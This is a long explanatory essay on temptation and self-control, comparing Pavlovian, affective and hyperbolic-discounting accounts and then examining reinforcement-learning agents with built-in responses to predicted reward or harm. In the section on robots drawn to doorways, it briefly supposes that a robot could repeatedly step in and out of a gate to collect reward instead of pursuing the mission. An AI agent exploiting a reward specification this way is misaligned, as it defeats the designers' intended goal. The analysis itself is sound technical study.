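Suppose a dieter decides to eat no cakes, then passes a bakery and buys a cream bun. According to the 2006 account, the sight and smell of the bun trigger an approach response. The dieter may reach for the bun while still valuing the diet more.

In Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's theory, both the bun and the diet motivate the deliberative system, while only the bun motivates the affective system, more strongly when it is close. The deliberative system can override the affective one, but this requires willpower, which takes effort. A later paper, *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, keeps this division. Its deliberative processes have a broad, goal-based perspective, and its affective processes include emotions and other motivational states.

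As a simplified example, suppose the bun is worth 6 now, keeping to the diet is worth 10 later, and the effort of resisting subtracts *h* for each unit of pleasure given up. Buying the bun is worth 6 and walking past is worth 10 − 6*h*, so the dieter walks past only if *h* is below 2/3. The effort affects the choice in the same way as multiplying the immediate pleasure by 1 + *h*, or dividing all later value by 1 + *h*. This is why a model with two systems can look like a single system that undervalues the future. Dayan and colleagues report that the model of Loewenstein and O'Donoghue produces hyperbolic discounting if people ignore the effort that willpower will take in the future.

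The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats hyperbolic discounting as the basic fact, and his *Pleasure and Aversion* (2009) gives the evidence for it. A delayed reward loses value steeply at first and more slowly afterwards:

value now = value if immediate ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

Suppose *k*, which measures impatience, is 1 per day, and the benefit of the diet, still worth 10, arrives a day after the bun. At the counter, the bun is worth 6 and the diet 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the dieter buys the bun. A day earlier, the bun was worth 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the diet 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, so the dieter planned to resist. If each day of delay instead reduced value by the same proportion, the dieter would make the same choice at both times.

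Ainslie's dieter therefore has no conflict in the usual sense at the counter, because the bun is worth more to them at that moment. Their present preference conflicts instead with what they preferred yesterday and will wish tomorrow they had chosen. The philosopher Nora Heinzelmann sees this as a limitation of delay discounting. In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, she points out that it assumes people choose what they value most, so it cannot describe someone who orders dessert while sincerely judging that it would be better not to. Both the 2006 account and the two-system theory can describe that person.

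### When the reward is near but out of reach

The three explanations are easier to tell apart if the dieter can have the bun immediately but cannot get it by approaching it. For example, the bun could be behind thick glass, and the dieter could tick "yes" or "no" on a form before a waiter brings the bun or takes it away.

| Explanation | What happens to the temptation |
|---|---|
| Pavlovian approach (Dayan and colleagues) | Largely disappears, because ticking "yes" is no more an approach than ticking "no" |
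| Affective system (Loewenstein and O'Donoghue) | Remains if the bun still arouses appetite |
| Hyperbolic discounting (Ainslie) | Stays the same, because the delay is the same |

The first prediction assumes that the dieter has not learned to treat the word "yes" as a cue for food.

A shopping experiment comes close to this test. *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice* (Bushong, King and colleagues, 2010) found that people bid 40–61% more for items in front of them than for items they saw only as a picture or description. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, when the researchers put a plexiglass barrier between the person and the item, bids fell to the level for pictures and text. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the Pavlovian response is more likely when contact is possible.

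Hyperbolic discounting does not easily explain this result, because the barrier did not change when people would get the item. The two-system theory can explain it only if the barrier also weakened people's feelings about the item. The result supports a Pavlovian influence but does not quite match the 2006 model, which gives its bonus to approach. Naming a price is not an approach, so the possibility of contact seems to have changed how much people valued the item, or at least how much they would pay for it.

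Other evidence suggests that temptation does not depend only on approach. Ainslie reports that people and animals switch to the smaller, earlier reward as it gets closer in time, even when it is never available immediately. Dayan and colleagues accept that Pavlovian responses cannot explain all hyperbolic discounting, since people also discount this way in purely cognitive tasks with nothing to approach.

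Loewenstein (1996) had already argued in *Out of Control* that hyperbolic discounting is also incomplete, because it does not explain why cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls. The smell does not make the cookies available any sooner. In his view, a short delay makes people impulsive only if it triggers a state such as hunger or craving. He cites a study of pregnant women, most of whom said they did not want anaesthesia during childbirth. Most of those who had declined it changed their minds once labour began and they were in pain. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that some would have changed their minds as labour drew near, but none did. This supports an affective influence that does not depend on approach behaviour, because asking for an anaesthetic is not a fixed response to pain.

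Loewenstein also describes Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a better one. They found waiting harder when either treat was in view, but waited longer when they saw a photograph of the treat. Heinzelmann notes that delay discounting does not easily explain why a child would start to wait and then give up. The better treat gets closer as time passes, so a child who first thought it worth waiting for should think so even more later. A pull that acts from moment to moment explains this more easily. For example, a child with a 2% chance of grabbing the treat in any ten seconds has only about a 16% chance of lasting fifteen minutes, even if the child prefers to wait throughout.

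### What the will does

Ainslie and others describe the will as the faculty that protects long-term preferences from short-term temptation. On the 2006 account, it does so by lowering the Pavlovian weight ω.

This alone does not explain self-control. If a dieter walks past the bakery on Monday and goes in on Tuesday, the model can fit both days by using a lower ω on Monday. But unless something else determines ω, the fitted number only redescribes what the dieter did. The model also doesn't specify why lowering ω should be difficult. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2020) reports that most authors agree that people use willpower to resist temptations while they are present, without prior commitment, and that this takes effort, which limits its use. The equations include no term for effort, although Dayan and colleagues describe planning as more effortful than Pavlovian control.

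If self-control works by lowering ω, it should weaken the influence of every cue in a situation, including cues that favour the right action. In a go/no-go task, someone who exerts self-control should therefore get better at withholding to win but slightly worse at pressing to win. Self-control could also work by changing the value of a single cue, without weakening the influence of the others. Some of the children in Mischel's experiments waited longer when told to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs, which looks more like a change in the value of the chocolate than a general reduction in ω.

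The theories of how control is inferred and the brain recordings described earlier offer part of an explanation, because they link ω to something other than the choices it is supposed to explain. For example, frontal theta activity is correlated with weaker Pavlovian bias, which gives a separate measure of whether the brain is restraining the response. But this correlation does not show how a person could lower ω deliberately.

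Ainslie's own account of willpower explains more. He proposes that a person resists by treating today's choice as a test case for similar choices later. In the earlier example, the dieter at the counter valued the bun at 6 and the diet at 5. If the dieter expects to make the same choice every day for five days, starting now, the buns total 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 13.7 and the diet totals 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.5. The dieter now prefers to resist, although neither the bun nor the impatience has changed. Ainslie supports this with experiments in which people and animals chose the larger, later reward more often when they had to choose for a whole series at once. He adds that people who rely on this method too heavily can become rigid, because any exception seems to predict many more.

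Ainslie's mechanism works without a separate faculty of will, but the person must be able to predict their own future behaviour. It would do little against a purely Pavlovian pull, because the 2006 model adds the bonus no matter how well the person has reasoned about what is best. Against such a pull, the dieter would do better to take a street that doesn't pass the bakery.

### Reward and value in place of desire

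Philosophers call this problem weakness of will. On the usual view of action, a person who judges one option better than another, and believes they are free to choose either, will try for the better one if they try for either. Yet people seem to knowingly choose the option they judge worse.

The philosopher Julia Haas, in the same Brains Blog roundtable, proposes to solve the problem by replacing desire with two ideas from reinforcement learning. Reward is how desirable something is in itself, and value is the total reward a person can expect from a situation. Haas describes three systems that estimate value: a hardwired Pavlovian one, a habitual one and a deliberative one. Each estimates how accurate its prediction is, and the system with the highest estimated accuracy controls the choice, even if it predicts less value than another. If a person's judgment comes from the deliberative system,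 they can judge one action best and do another when a different system is in control.

On this view there are several kinds of weakness of will. The philosopher Donald Davidson described remembering in bed that he had not brushed his teeth, deciding it would be better to stay there, and getting up to brush them anyway. Haas attributes this to the habitual system, which usually does well in familiar situations. J. L. Austin described a diner who helps himself to too much ice cream, calmly and knowing that he shouldn't. In this case, Haas suggests that an attractive option early in a plan makes the person stop considering the alternatives. The experiment Haas cites, by Huys, Eshel and colleagues, found that people stopped planning ahead when they came to a large loss, so applying it to an attractive dessert is a further assumption.

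Haas's rule for choosing between systems does not easily explain the pigeons' behaviour. Once a bird has learned the omission rule, its action values are more accurate than its state value, so the instrumental controller should take over and the pecking should stop, but Schwartz's birds kept pecking. The 2006 model can explain this because it mixes the two sets of preferences, and ω can stay high even when the Pavlovian prediction is poor. Haas's approach could adopt such a mixture, but a system could then influence behaviour without being accurate.

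Another contributor, Zina Ward, objects more generally that a view that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". The experiments give reasonable support for separating Pavlovian from instrumental influences on action, but less for separating the values behind them.

Timothy Schroeder's earlier theory, which Haas builds on, keeps the idea of desire and defines it through reward. To want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. By this definition, the pigeon has one relevant desire, for grain. The light matters to the bird only because it has come before grain, so approaching the light does not require a second desire. The dieter probably has two, since the taste of the bun and being slim can both be rewards.

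Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, instead asks what counts as self-control. Most philosophers define it as acting on the more valuable of two motives. Koi defines it as keeping behaviour in line with an intention despite a competing motivation, whether or not the person thinks the intention is good. In an example from Alfred Mele, a boy called Bruce joins a burglary under pressure from his friends although he thinks it is wrong, and then needs self-control not to run away. Koi adds the example of a professional athlete who believes she should retire but forces herself to train through pain.

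This fits the 2006 model well in one respect, because a lower ω strengthens whatever the instrumental controller favours, whether or not that serves a worthwhile goal. Koi makes no claim about the mechanism of self-control and doubts that there is only one, so lowering ω could be one of several.

His definition also helps with the question of desire, because the competing motivation does not have to be something the person values. In Koi's example, he picks up his phone to text his mother, sees a notification about an administrative newsletter and opens it, although he does not think the newsletter matters more. But the definition requires an intention, meaning a commitment to a plan. A pigeon probably does not have one, in which case the definition would not apply to the bird even if it learned to stop pecking.

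### Is the Pavlovian response only a reflex?

A sceptic could object that the Pavlovian response does not express a desire. Someone who wants food tends to do things that bring food and to stop when those things no longer work, but the pigeon keeps pecking even when pecking cancels the food. On this view the peck is more like a sneeze during a concert, which can spoil what a person wants without showing that they also wanted to make a noise.

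Pigeons peck less under an omission rule than when food is free, so their behaviour is partly sensitive to its consequences. The 2006 model can explain this without any change in the Pavlovian response itself. At μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the omission rule cuts the model bird's pecking from 98% of trials to 62%. If the light predicted only as much food as it does under the omission rule, but pecking did not affect the food, the bird would peck on 82% of trials. So the drop from 98% to 82% comes from the light predicting less food, and the further drop to 62% comes from the instrumental controller learning that pecking loses the food.

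Schwartz and Williams's experiment with red and white keys supports the second part, but it does not show which controller produced the reduction in pecking. The birds' overall behavior was sensitive to the consequences of pecking, but the Pavlovian response itself may not have been.

The effects of changes in need are harder to reconcile with the objection. Rats short of salt suddenly approached the salt lever they had avoided, so their response depended on what salt was worth to them at the time. One would expect this of a desire but not of a fixed reflex.

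A response can depend on a need without involving a desire in the full sense. A hungry dog salivates more at a bell than a well-fed one, but few people would say that it salivates in order to get food. The salt experiment also did not test whether the rats would stop approaching if approaching kept them from getting the salt. Specific transfer is a better case for the sceptic, because after nausea training it depended on neither the consequences nor the food's value.

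Ainslie rejects the idea of a separate reflex and argues that even tics and panic depend on very brief rewards. He mentions a surgeon with Tourette's syndrome whose symptoms disappear when he operates. Ainslie thinks that any response a strong enough incentive can suppress must itself compete for reward. But he defines reward as whatever makes the process it follows more likely to happen again, so every persistent response would count as rewarded. The claim is therefore hard to test unless someone can identify the reward separately. For pecking, the obvious candidate was the light going out, and some pigeons kept pecking without it.

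### Which features of a conflict of desires are present

If a conflict of desires means that a person or animal has two desires for incompatible outcomes, the clash would need three features to count as one. The pigeon's case and the dieter's case differ in which of the three they have.

| Feature | Pigeon on an omission schedule | Dieter at a bakery |
|---|---|---|
| The pull of each response depends on what the outcome is worth now | Probably, judging from rats and salt | Partly, since the bun may attract even a dieter who is not hungry |
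| Each response changes when it no longer brings about its outcome | Shown only for the instrumental controller | Not tested for the pull of the bun |
| The responses serve different outcomes | No, unless the bird values contact with the key for its own sake | Yes, the taste of the bun and the benefits of the diet |

The pigeon's clash therefore probably involves one desire, for grain, rather than two in conflict. That desire seems to affect behaviour in two ways, one of which does not adjust to the results. Calling the peck a mere reflex would be misleading, because the same desire seems to determine how strongly the pigeon pecks. The dieter's clash usually is a conflict of desires, and a Pavlovian pull towards the bun can make it worse.

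The weakest part of this conclusion is the assumption that the pigeon does not value contact with the key for its own sake. An experimenter could test this by letting the bird cover the key before it lights up and still delivering grain when the key is covered. In another setting, Ainslie found that nonhuman animals sometimes chose in advance to remove a tempting smaller reward. In the 2006 model with ω = 0.8, a trained bird eats on about 38% of trials with the key uncovered and would eat on all of them with it covered, so a bird that wants only grain should learn to cover the key. If a bird learned that covering the key brings more grain but still left it uncovered and pecked it, that would be better evidence of a second desire than the pecking itself.

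## Artificial agents built with a fixed response to predicted reward

Researchers have to infer from behaviour that animals and people have a Pavlovian controller, but engineers can build one into an artificial agent and measure how much it reduces performance. Many of these agents have a fixed response to predicted harm, and a few also have one to predicted reward.

### A prediction and a threshold

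In what engineers call "Pavlovian control," an agent learns to predict a signal, which need not be a reward. A hand-written rule then produces one fixed action when the prediction passes a threshold and another when it does not. Learning changes when the response occurs but not what the response is. Researchers have used the method to time electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for walking, and to send warning vibrations to the user of a robotic arm.

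Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, built a game around such a rule. A player moves along a line of seven squares and gains 0.5 units of heat for each step spent on the middle square, which is in the sun. When the heat gauge is full, it empties and the player gets a point. From time to time a cold wind blows, and the player loses all the heat in the gauge unless they are on one of the two end squares. These are three steps from the sun, so a player who stays in the sun until the wind starts will lose the heat.

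Suppose the wind blows for two steps out of every ten. The agent learns to predict how many windy steps are coming, with each step further ahead counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Once the agent has learned the pattern, its prediction *n* steps before a gust is

prediction = 2.92 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

The prediction rises from 1.26 nine steps before a gust to 1.91 five steps before, 2.13 four steps before and 2.92 on the last calm step. Pilarski and colleagues set the threshold at 2.05, so with accurate predictions the warning starts four steps before the gust.

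The table shows how other thresholds would affect a player that heads for shelter whenever the warning is on and during the first of the two windy steps, and otherwise heads for the sun. A player that sets out for the sun during the second windy step leaves shelter only as the wind drops. The points are for a gauge that holds 6 units and a game of 1,000 steps, calculated from the published settings.

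| Threshold | Warning starts | Steps in the sun per gust | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Always on | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7 steps ahead | 0 | 0 |
| 2.05 | 4 steps ahead | 3 | 25 |
| 2.2 | 3 steps ahead | 4 | 33 |
| 2.5 | 2 steps ahead | 5, but the wind takes the heat | 0 |

A warning one step too early costs this player a quarter of its points, and a warning one step too late costs all of them. (Pilarski and colleagues put the maximum at 50 points, from one point every second gust. By this calculation, a player that always shelters could reach 50 only with a gauge of 4.)

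### Warnings that help and warnings that don't

In the experiments, the player had a partner, a second program that made the predictions. The partner's only input was whether the wind was blowing, though most versions also had some way of keeping time. It sent a 1 when its prediction passed the threshold and a 0 otherwise. The player received this signal along with its position, its heat and whether the wind was blowing, and it learned what to do by ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the partner's signal was a fixed response. The meaning of the 1 was not built into the player, so the player could learn to ignore it.

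Pilarski and colleagues compared players with no partner, a partner that learned, or an "oracle" partner with exact information about when the next gust would come. The gusts came at regular intervals, at random intervals, or at intervals that drifted by up to a step each time. They ran each combination 30 times, for 5,000 games of 1,000 steps.

With a gauge of 6, players without a partner earned nothing, because standing in the sun for the eight calm steps brings only 4 units of heat and the next gust removes them. Players with the oracle often did best, and most players with a learning partner also earned points under all three kinds of wind. With regular gusts, learning partners gave consistent warnings after about 200 steps. When the gusts were irregular, how the partner kept time mattered. Players whose partner had no clock and learned slowly earned about 30 points per game in regular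 wind and fewer than 0.01 in irregular wind.

With a gauge of 4 and regular gusts, eight calm steps are now just enough to fill the gauge, so a player that stands in the sun and ignores the wind can earn about one point per gust, or 100 per game. A player that follows the rule used for the table, with the oracle's warnings coming three steps ahead, earns about 50. Pilarski and colleagues found that players without a partner learned to stay in the sun, while players with the oracle did worse despite having more information. They suggest that learning to ignore a signal takes longer than learning without it.

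They also wrote a player by hand that always obeyed the warning, and they note that this policy is not the best in some versions of the game. This player is closest to a pigeon on an omission schedule, because it responds to the signal the same way whether or not doing so helps. With three steps' warning and the rule used for the table, going to shelter raises the score from 0 to about 33 when the gauge holds 6, but lowers it from 100 to 50 when the gauge holds 4. The wind and the accuracy of the prediction are the same in both cases, so a correct prediction is not enough to make a fixed response worthwhile.

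### One person in virtual reality

*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study in which a human participant played the game by walking between a patch of sun and shelter in a virtual forest. The gauge took almost 27 seconds to fill in the sun, and four-second gusts came about every 20 seconds. When the partner's prediction passed the threshold, the controller in the participant's right hand vibrated.

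The COVID-19 pandemic prevented outside recruitment, so the only participant was a 40-year-old member of the research team. He completed 90 five-minute trials, ten for each combination of three kinds of wind and three partner conditions. In one condition he had no partner, and in the other two his partners differed only in how they kept time. The partner with the coarser clock learned faster. With regular gusts, it gave useful warnings after the second gust, while the one with the finer clock needed six or seven.

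The partners made no reliable difference to the number of points under any kind of wind (the smallest p-value was 0.076). With regular gusts, the wind caught the participant for less time with either partner than when he was alone. With random gusts, only the partner with the coarse clock had this effect (p = 0.028), but the participant also spent less time in the sun with it and gained less heat than he did alone (p = 0.015).

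When the gauge was almost full, the participant sometimes stayed in the sun after a vibration warned him, trying to bank the point before the wind arrived. He succeeded 14 times, 13 of them with the partner that had the coarse clock, which usually gave more notice than he needed. The study is too small to show how people in general would respond, and this participant knew how the partners worked. It does illustrate an advantage of putting the reflex in the signal and leaving the movement to a controller that can learn, since the player can ignore the signal when responding would lose him the point.

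### Robots drawn to doorways

In two papers, largely the same team in Italy builds the Pavlovian response into an agent's choice of movement. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture and a first simulation. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations and more tests.

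In both papers, four simulated robots search a building for a radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre squares. They can move in four directions or hover. The mission ends when their combined measurements could locate the beacon to within a set error, which is half a metre in the second paper. The map contains two kinds of cue, gates and areas without GPS. Gates, such as doorways, can lead to a direct line of sight to the beacon. In areas without GPS, the robots' estimates of their own position have an error of about 10 metres in each direction.

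Each robot in the second paper learns a state value *v* and an action value *Q* for each move. Both learn from the same rewards and at the same rate, as in the shared-value account. The robot then scores each move:

score = *Q*(move) + β × bonus

The bonus is +|*v*| if the move enters a gate from a place with no line of sight, −|*v*| if it enters an area without GPS, and 0 otherwise. It has to differ between moves because a term that is the same for every move, such as *v*, cancels in the softmax rule. Shan and colleagues fix β at 1, which corresponds to a Pavlovian weight ω of one half.

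The full version also has a planner. After each real step, the robot replays two remembered steps to improve a second set of action values. It then combines the planned and habitual values, weighting each by how reliable it has recently been. Another term penalizes every step more as the battery runs down and time passes. The weights on habit and planning therefore adapt to experience, but the weight on the Pavlovian bonus does not.

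Both papers compare robots with and without the bonus, and with and without planning:

| | Guidi and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Simulations averaged | 60 | 40 |
| Reward for entering a gate | +5 | +8 |
| Reward for entering an area without GPS | −5 | −8 |
| Penalty for a collision | 2 | 1.2 |

Guidi and colleagues found that robots with the bonus learned a competent route far earlier than robots without it, and that robots with both the bonus and planning did best. They report these results only as curves. Shan and colleagues found the same order, and the version with both stabilized after about 200 episodes. In their example, robots with the bonus but no planner completed the mission in 31 steps by the end of training. Robots with a planner but no bonus also found the beacon, but their routes skirted the area without GPS.

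Without the bonus, the robots also came to depend heavily on the planner, whereas with it they kept a more even mixture of planning and habit. Shan and colleagues attribute this to habitual values becoming more reliable once the robots stopped wandering into areas where rewards were hard to predict.

Neither paper reports that the bonus hurt performance, but neither tests a task in which the bonus favours the wrong action. The gates that earn the bonus lead towards the beacon, and the areas to avoid make measurements worse, so the built-in response suits the task. The designers also specified which kinds of place are good and bad for the robots. The direction of the response does not depend on the learned value, because the bonus uses the size of *v* and ignores its sign. A robot in a situation worth −10 would be drawn to a gate as strongly as one in a situation worth +10.

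A misleading gate would probably cause the robot serious trouble. Near a gate, a typical state value might be 50. With the discount of 0.98 per step that Shan and colleagues use, a step in the wrong direction delays the robot by two steps and lowers that value by about 4%, or 2 points. The bonus for entering the gate is 50, so it would easily outweigh the learned preference for the better direction. The robot also follows its highest score more strictly as training goes on. If the gate led to a dead end, the robot could come out and be drawn straight back in.

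The equations calculate the team's accuracy afresh at every step, so crossing an area without GPS on the way to the beacon does not make the final measurement less accurate. If the designers had not set a penalty of 8 for entering, a short cut through the area would be a good idea. A map with such a short cut would show how many extra steps the team takes to avoid the area.

It is also unclear how much of the attraction to gates is Pavlovian, because entering a gate earns its own reward. As written, the equations give a robot 8 points every time it enters a gate from a place with no line of sight, so it could step in and out and collect 8 points every second step. At a discount of 0.98, this adds up to about 202 points, or at least 178 after the penalties for battery use and time, compared with a single reward of 100 points for finding the beacon. The robots in the published example did find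 the beacon, so either they did not learn to do this or the software rewards each gate only once. But if a robot did do this, it would be pursuing a second goal, and its attraction to gates could be explained without a reflex.

The two papers give reasonable evidence that a hand-written attraction speeds up early learning when the designer has chosen the cues well. They cannot show that an agent would develop such an attraction from reward alone, because the rule is built into the robot from the first episode. They also use the same method and nearly the same map, so the second paper adds little evidence that the benefit would carry over to other tasks.

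### A separate memory for harm

A response to harm has an advantage for safe exploration that a response to reward lacks. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds rewards and punishments together, so later gains can cancel out early losses. If a route brings 5 points of pain and then 10 of reward, its value is 5, which does not show that the route hurts. Mahajan and colleagues argue that keeping a separate memory of what is painful lets an agent be careful while it is still learning.

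Mahajan and colleagues' simulations showed that such caution can reduce efficiency when the weight is fixed. Their agent did better when the weight depended on uncertainty, so that the fear response was strong in a new place and weakened as the agent learned. They also had people approach or withdraw in a simple virtual reality task, and the flexible version of the model captured both their choices and their reaction times. They describe this as a basic test.

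The weight follows a running average of the size of the agent's prediction errors, ignoring their sign, as the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes. If each new error counts for a tenth of the average, then after 20 steps with no errors the average falls to 12% of its starting value (0.9 to the power 20), and learned action values determine most decisions. But in a place that causes pain at random on half of all visits, the errors never fade, as with the pigeon that eats on half its trials. The agent would then stay cautious even if it knew the odds exactly and the reward was worth the risk.

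This differs from the theory of Dorfman and Gershman, in which the weight depends on how much control the agent has over outcomes. The two rules would produce different behaviour in a dangerous place where the agent's actions determine the outcome but the agent has not yet learned how. The rule based on uncertainty favours withdrawal there, while the rule based on control favours trying things out once there is some evidence that actions matter. Withdrawal is safer but gives the agent less chance to discover that it has control.

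Other designs learn about harm separately from reward without using a Pavlovian response. Shan and colleagues describe MaxPain, a framework that learns one set of action values for reward and another for punishment and explores more conservatively as a result. A later extension discounts the two signals differently and adapts their weights.

*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a stricter method. The agent first learns which actions are consistently undesirable. If it later picks a bad action while exploring, a rule blocks that action with high probability, and the agent must choose one whose learned safety value is at least average. If four actions have safety values of −10, −1, 0 and 1, the average is −2.5, so the rule leaves three actions available. This is the same as requiring that an action's advantage over choosing at random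 is not negative.

The block is useful as long as the dangers stay the same. If a new task makes a blocked action the best one, the agent can still learn this, but slowly. With a blocking probability of 0.95, only one attempt in twenty gets through on average, so learning that the action is now good would take about twenty times as many attempts. A lower blocking probability would speed up this learning but allow more accidents in the meantime.

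*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a driving system a fear signal with an upper limit. The system does not have to eliminate fear, but fear lowers an action's value by an amount that depends on an adjustable weight. A safety violation ends the attempt and carries a penalty large enough that any route to a violation within a certain number of steps is worth less than any safe route.

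For example, suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 after subtracting fear, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a crash comes after ten steps. The car could collect at most 6.5 before the crash, and the discount would cut the penalty to 35% of its size, so the penalty would have to exceed 18.7 to outweigh those rewards. If the crash came after twenty steps, the penalty would have to exceed 72. The guarantee therefore depends on how many steps ahead the designers choose to consider.

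Fear in this system changes the learned value of each action, whereas a Pavlovian response would be separate from those values and compete with them. A car with this system that brakes too often does so because its action values favour braking, and retraining it with a smaller weight on fear could correct them.

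## Whether training alone could give an agent such a response

The robots and the driving system described in the previous section respond to predicted reward or harm because engineers programmed them to. An agent without such a rule would have to learn the response in training. There is little reason to expect standard training to teach it, because the predicted value does not favour any particular action.

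### The critic's prediction as a baseline

Many agents that learn from reward use the actor-critic design described earlier. The actor's preference for an action goes up if the reward was more than the critic's prediction, *v*, and down if it was less, so *v* works as a baseline. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) restates the well-known result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the action.

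Suppose an agent on an omission schedule pecks and holds back equally often, earning a reward of 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking. The table shows how much its preference for holding back over pecking changes after each action, at a learning rate of 1.

| Baseline | After holding back | After pecking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

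A baseline of 1.2 is far too high, so even taking the correct action slightly lowers the agent's preference for it. But pecking lowers the preference for pecking by more, and the average update is the same as with any other baseline. However much reward the critic predicts, the prediction does not, on average, increase the agent's preference for pecking.

Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model adds *v* only to the preference for pecking. An actor-critic agent subtracts *v* from the result of whichever action it took, so it treats every action the same way.

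Such an agent could even unlearn a built-in push. In the 2006 model, the learned preference for holding back stops growing once the action values are right, so a large enough bonus can outweigh it permanently. An actor's preferences can keep growing without limit. Liu and colleagues prove that in simple choice tasks with one best action, the probability of choosing that action approaches 1, whether the baseline is zero, an average over several versions of the task, or exact for each version.

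Suppose an engineer adds a constant 4 to the preference for pecking, which is the full Pavlovian bonus at μ = 5, ω = 0.8 and *v* = 1. With average updates and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent reaches 90% correct in about 380 trials, compared with about 66 without the added constant. The constant slows learning but does not stop it, so a lasting response would need something that keeps renewing it.

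The baseline argument is about averages, but real agents learn from one sampled action at a time. Liu and colleagues studied agents that practise on several versions of a task with a critic that cannot tell the versions apart. In one example, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in a rich version and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a poor one. An agent that chooses at random earns an average of 0.9 in the rich version and 0.2 in the poor one, but the critic predicts 0.55, the average of the two, for both. Even the worst action in the rich version beats this prediction, so the agent strengthens whatever it did there, while even the best action in the poor version falls short of it.

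This can hurt performance. In 16 video games with randomly generated levels, giving the critic a separate output for each training level raised the agents' overall score on new levels by 40.8%. Predicted value does affect behaviour here, but it strengthens whichever action the agent happened to take, so the effect is closer to the learning bias in the go/no-go studies than to a Pavlovian response.

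The argument also assumes that the agent uses the critic only as a baseline. Many agents estimate the advantage of an action partly from the critic's prediction for the next situation, and that prediction does depend on the action. If the critic overestimates the value of the square next to a lit key, the agent learns to go there. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's updates in directions that make the critic's predictions easier to learn. The agent's attraction to the key is instrumental, because the agent goes where it has wrongly learned to expect reward. It should disappear when the critic's predictions become accurate, whereas the Pavlovian bonus in the 2006 model remains.

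### Features shared by the actor and the critic

The actor and the critic are often parts of one neural network. The shared part turns the input, such as an image, into numbers called features, and separate outputs use these to compute *v* and the action preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that sharing saves computation, but that the best features for predicting reward may not be the best for choosing actions. When the critic's prediction is wrong, training changes the shared features, which can also change the agent's actions.

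A network with a single feature *h* shows how a Pavlovian response could result. Suppose that

*v* = *u* × *h*

preference for approaching over holding back = *w* × *h*

and that *w* is positive because approaching things that predicted reward has paid off in the past. Now a new light comes on before a reward that arrives whatever the agent does. The critic's errors raise *h* for the light until *u* × *h* matches the reward. The preference for approaching the light is then (*w* ÷ *u*) × *v*, although approaching it has never earned anything. If *u* is 1, *w* is 2 and the light is worth 0.8, the preference is 1.6 and the agent approaches on 83% of trials instead of 50%.

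This push is proportional to *v*, like the bonus in the 2006 model, and its direction comes from the agent's earlier experience. Real networks have many features, however, and training might store the value of the light in features that the action output ignores, in which case there would be no push. Sharing features makes a Pavlovian response possible, but whether it appears has to be tested.

If the response comes from shared features, an agent with two separate networks should not acquire it when only the critic learns about the light. Further training on an omission schedule should also weaken it, since each lost reward lowers *w*. But lowering *w* also makes the agent worse at approaching things that lead to reward, so the response could last if the agent spends most of its training on tasks that reward approach.

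There is fairly good evidence that sharing features between the actor and the critic affects behaviour. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that shared features can make an agent rely on patterns that hold only in its training levels. Garcin and colleagues found that, with separate networks, the actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than with a shared network, and the critic's carried 35% more.

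The actor's features also carried 37% more information about state value than shared features did. An actor with its own network can therefore still detect signs of reward, and could learn from rewarded actions how to respond to them. Neither study tested whether agents approach a cue that merely predicts reward.

### Responses fixed by an earlier phase of training

Dayan and colleagues attribute Pavlovian responses to evolution. For an artificial agent, training on many tasks before the current one could play the same role.

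Whether such training produces a fixed response should depend partly on how long the agent has to learn each task. Suppose that in 95% of tasks, approaching a cue brings food on 60% of trials and holding back brings it on 40%, and that in the remaining tasks these figures are reversed. An agent that lives for 20 trials and always approaches gets 11.8 portions of food on average. Knowing from the start which kind of task it faced would raise this only to 12.

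Learning is also slow. The agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that approaching is right. Each approach without food divides the odds by 1.5, and each approach with food multiplies them by 1.5. In one of the reversed tasks, the odds take about 36 trials on average to fall to even. Training should therefore favour agents that always approach if lives are short, and agents that check whether approaching is right if lives last thousands of trials.

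Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found this kind of switch in trained networks. Their agents chose between an arm that always paid 0 and a risky arm whose average payment changed from one life to the next. These averages had a mean of −1 across lives, and the researchers varied their standard deviation. The risky arm is better in about 2% of lives when the standard deviation is 0.5, and in about 31% when it is 2. The network's weights stayed fixed during a life, so the agent could adapt only through its memory of recent choices and rewards.

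When exploration was worthwhile, the networks learned to explore and then chose the better arm. When it was not, they always chose the safe arm, even in lives in which the risky arm was better. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, near the boundary between these cases, where learning was slightly the better strategy. Some still never tried the risky arm.

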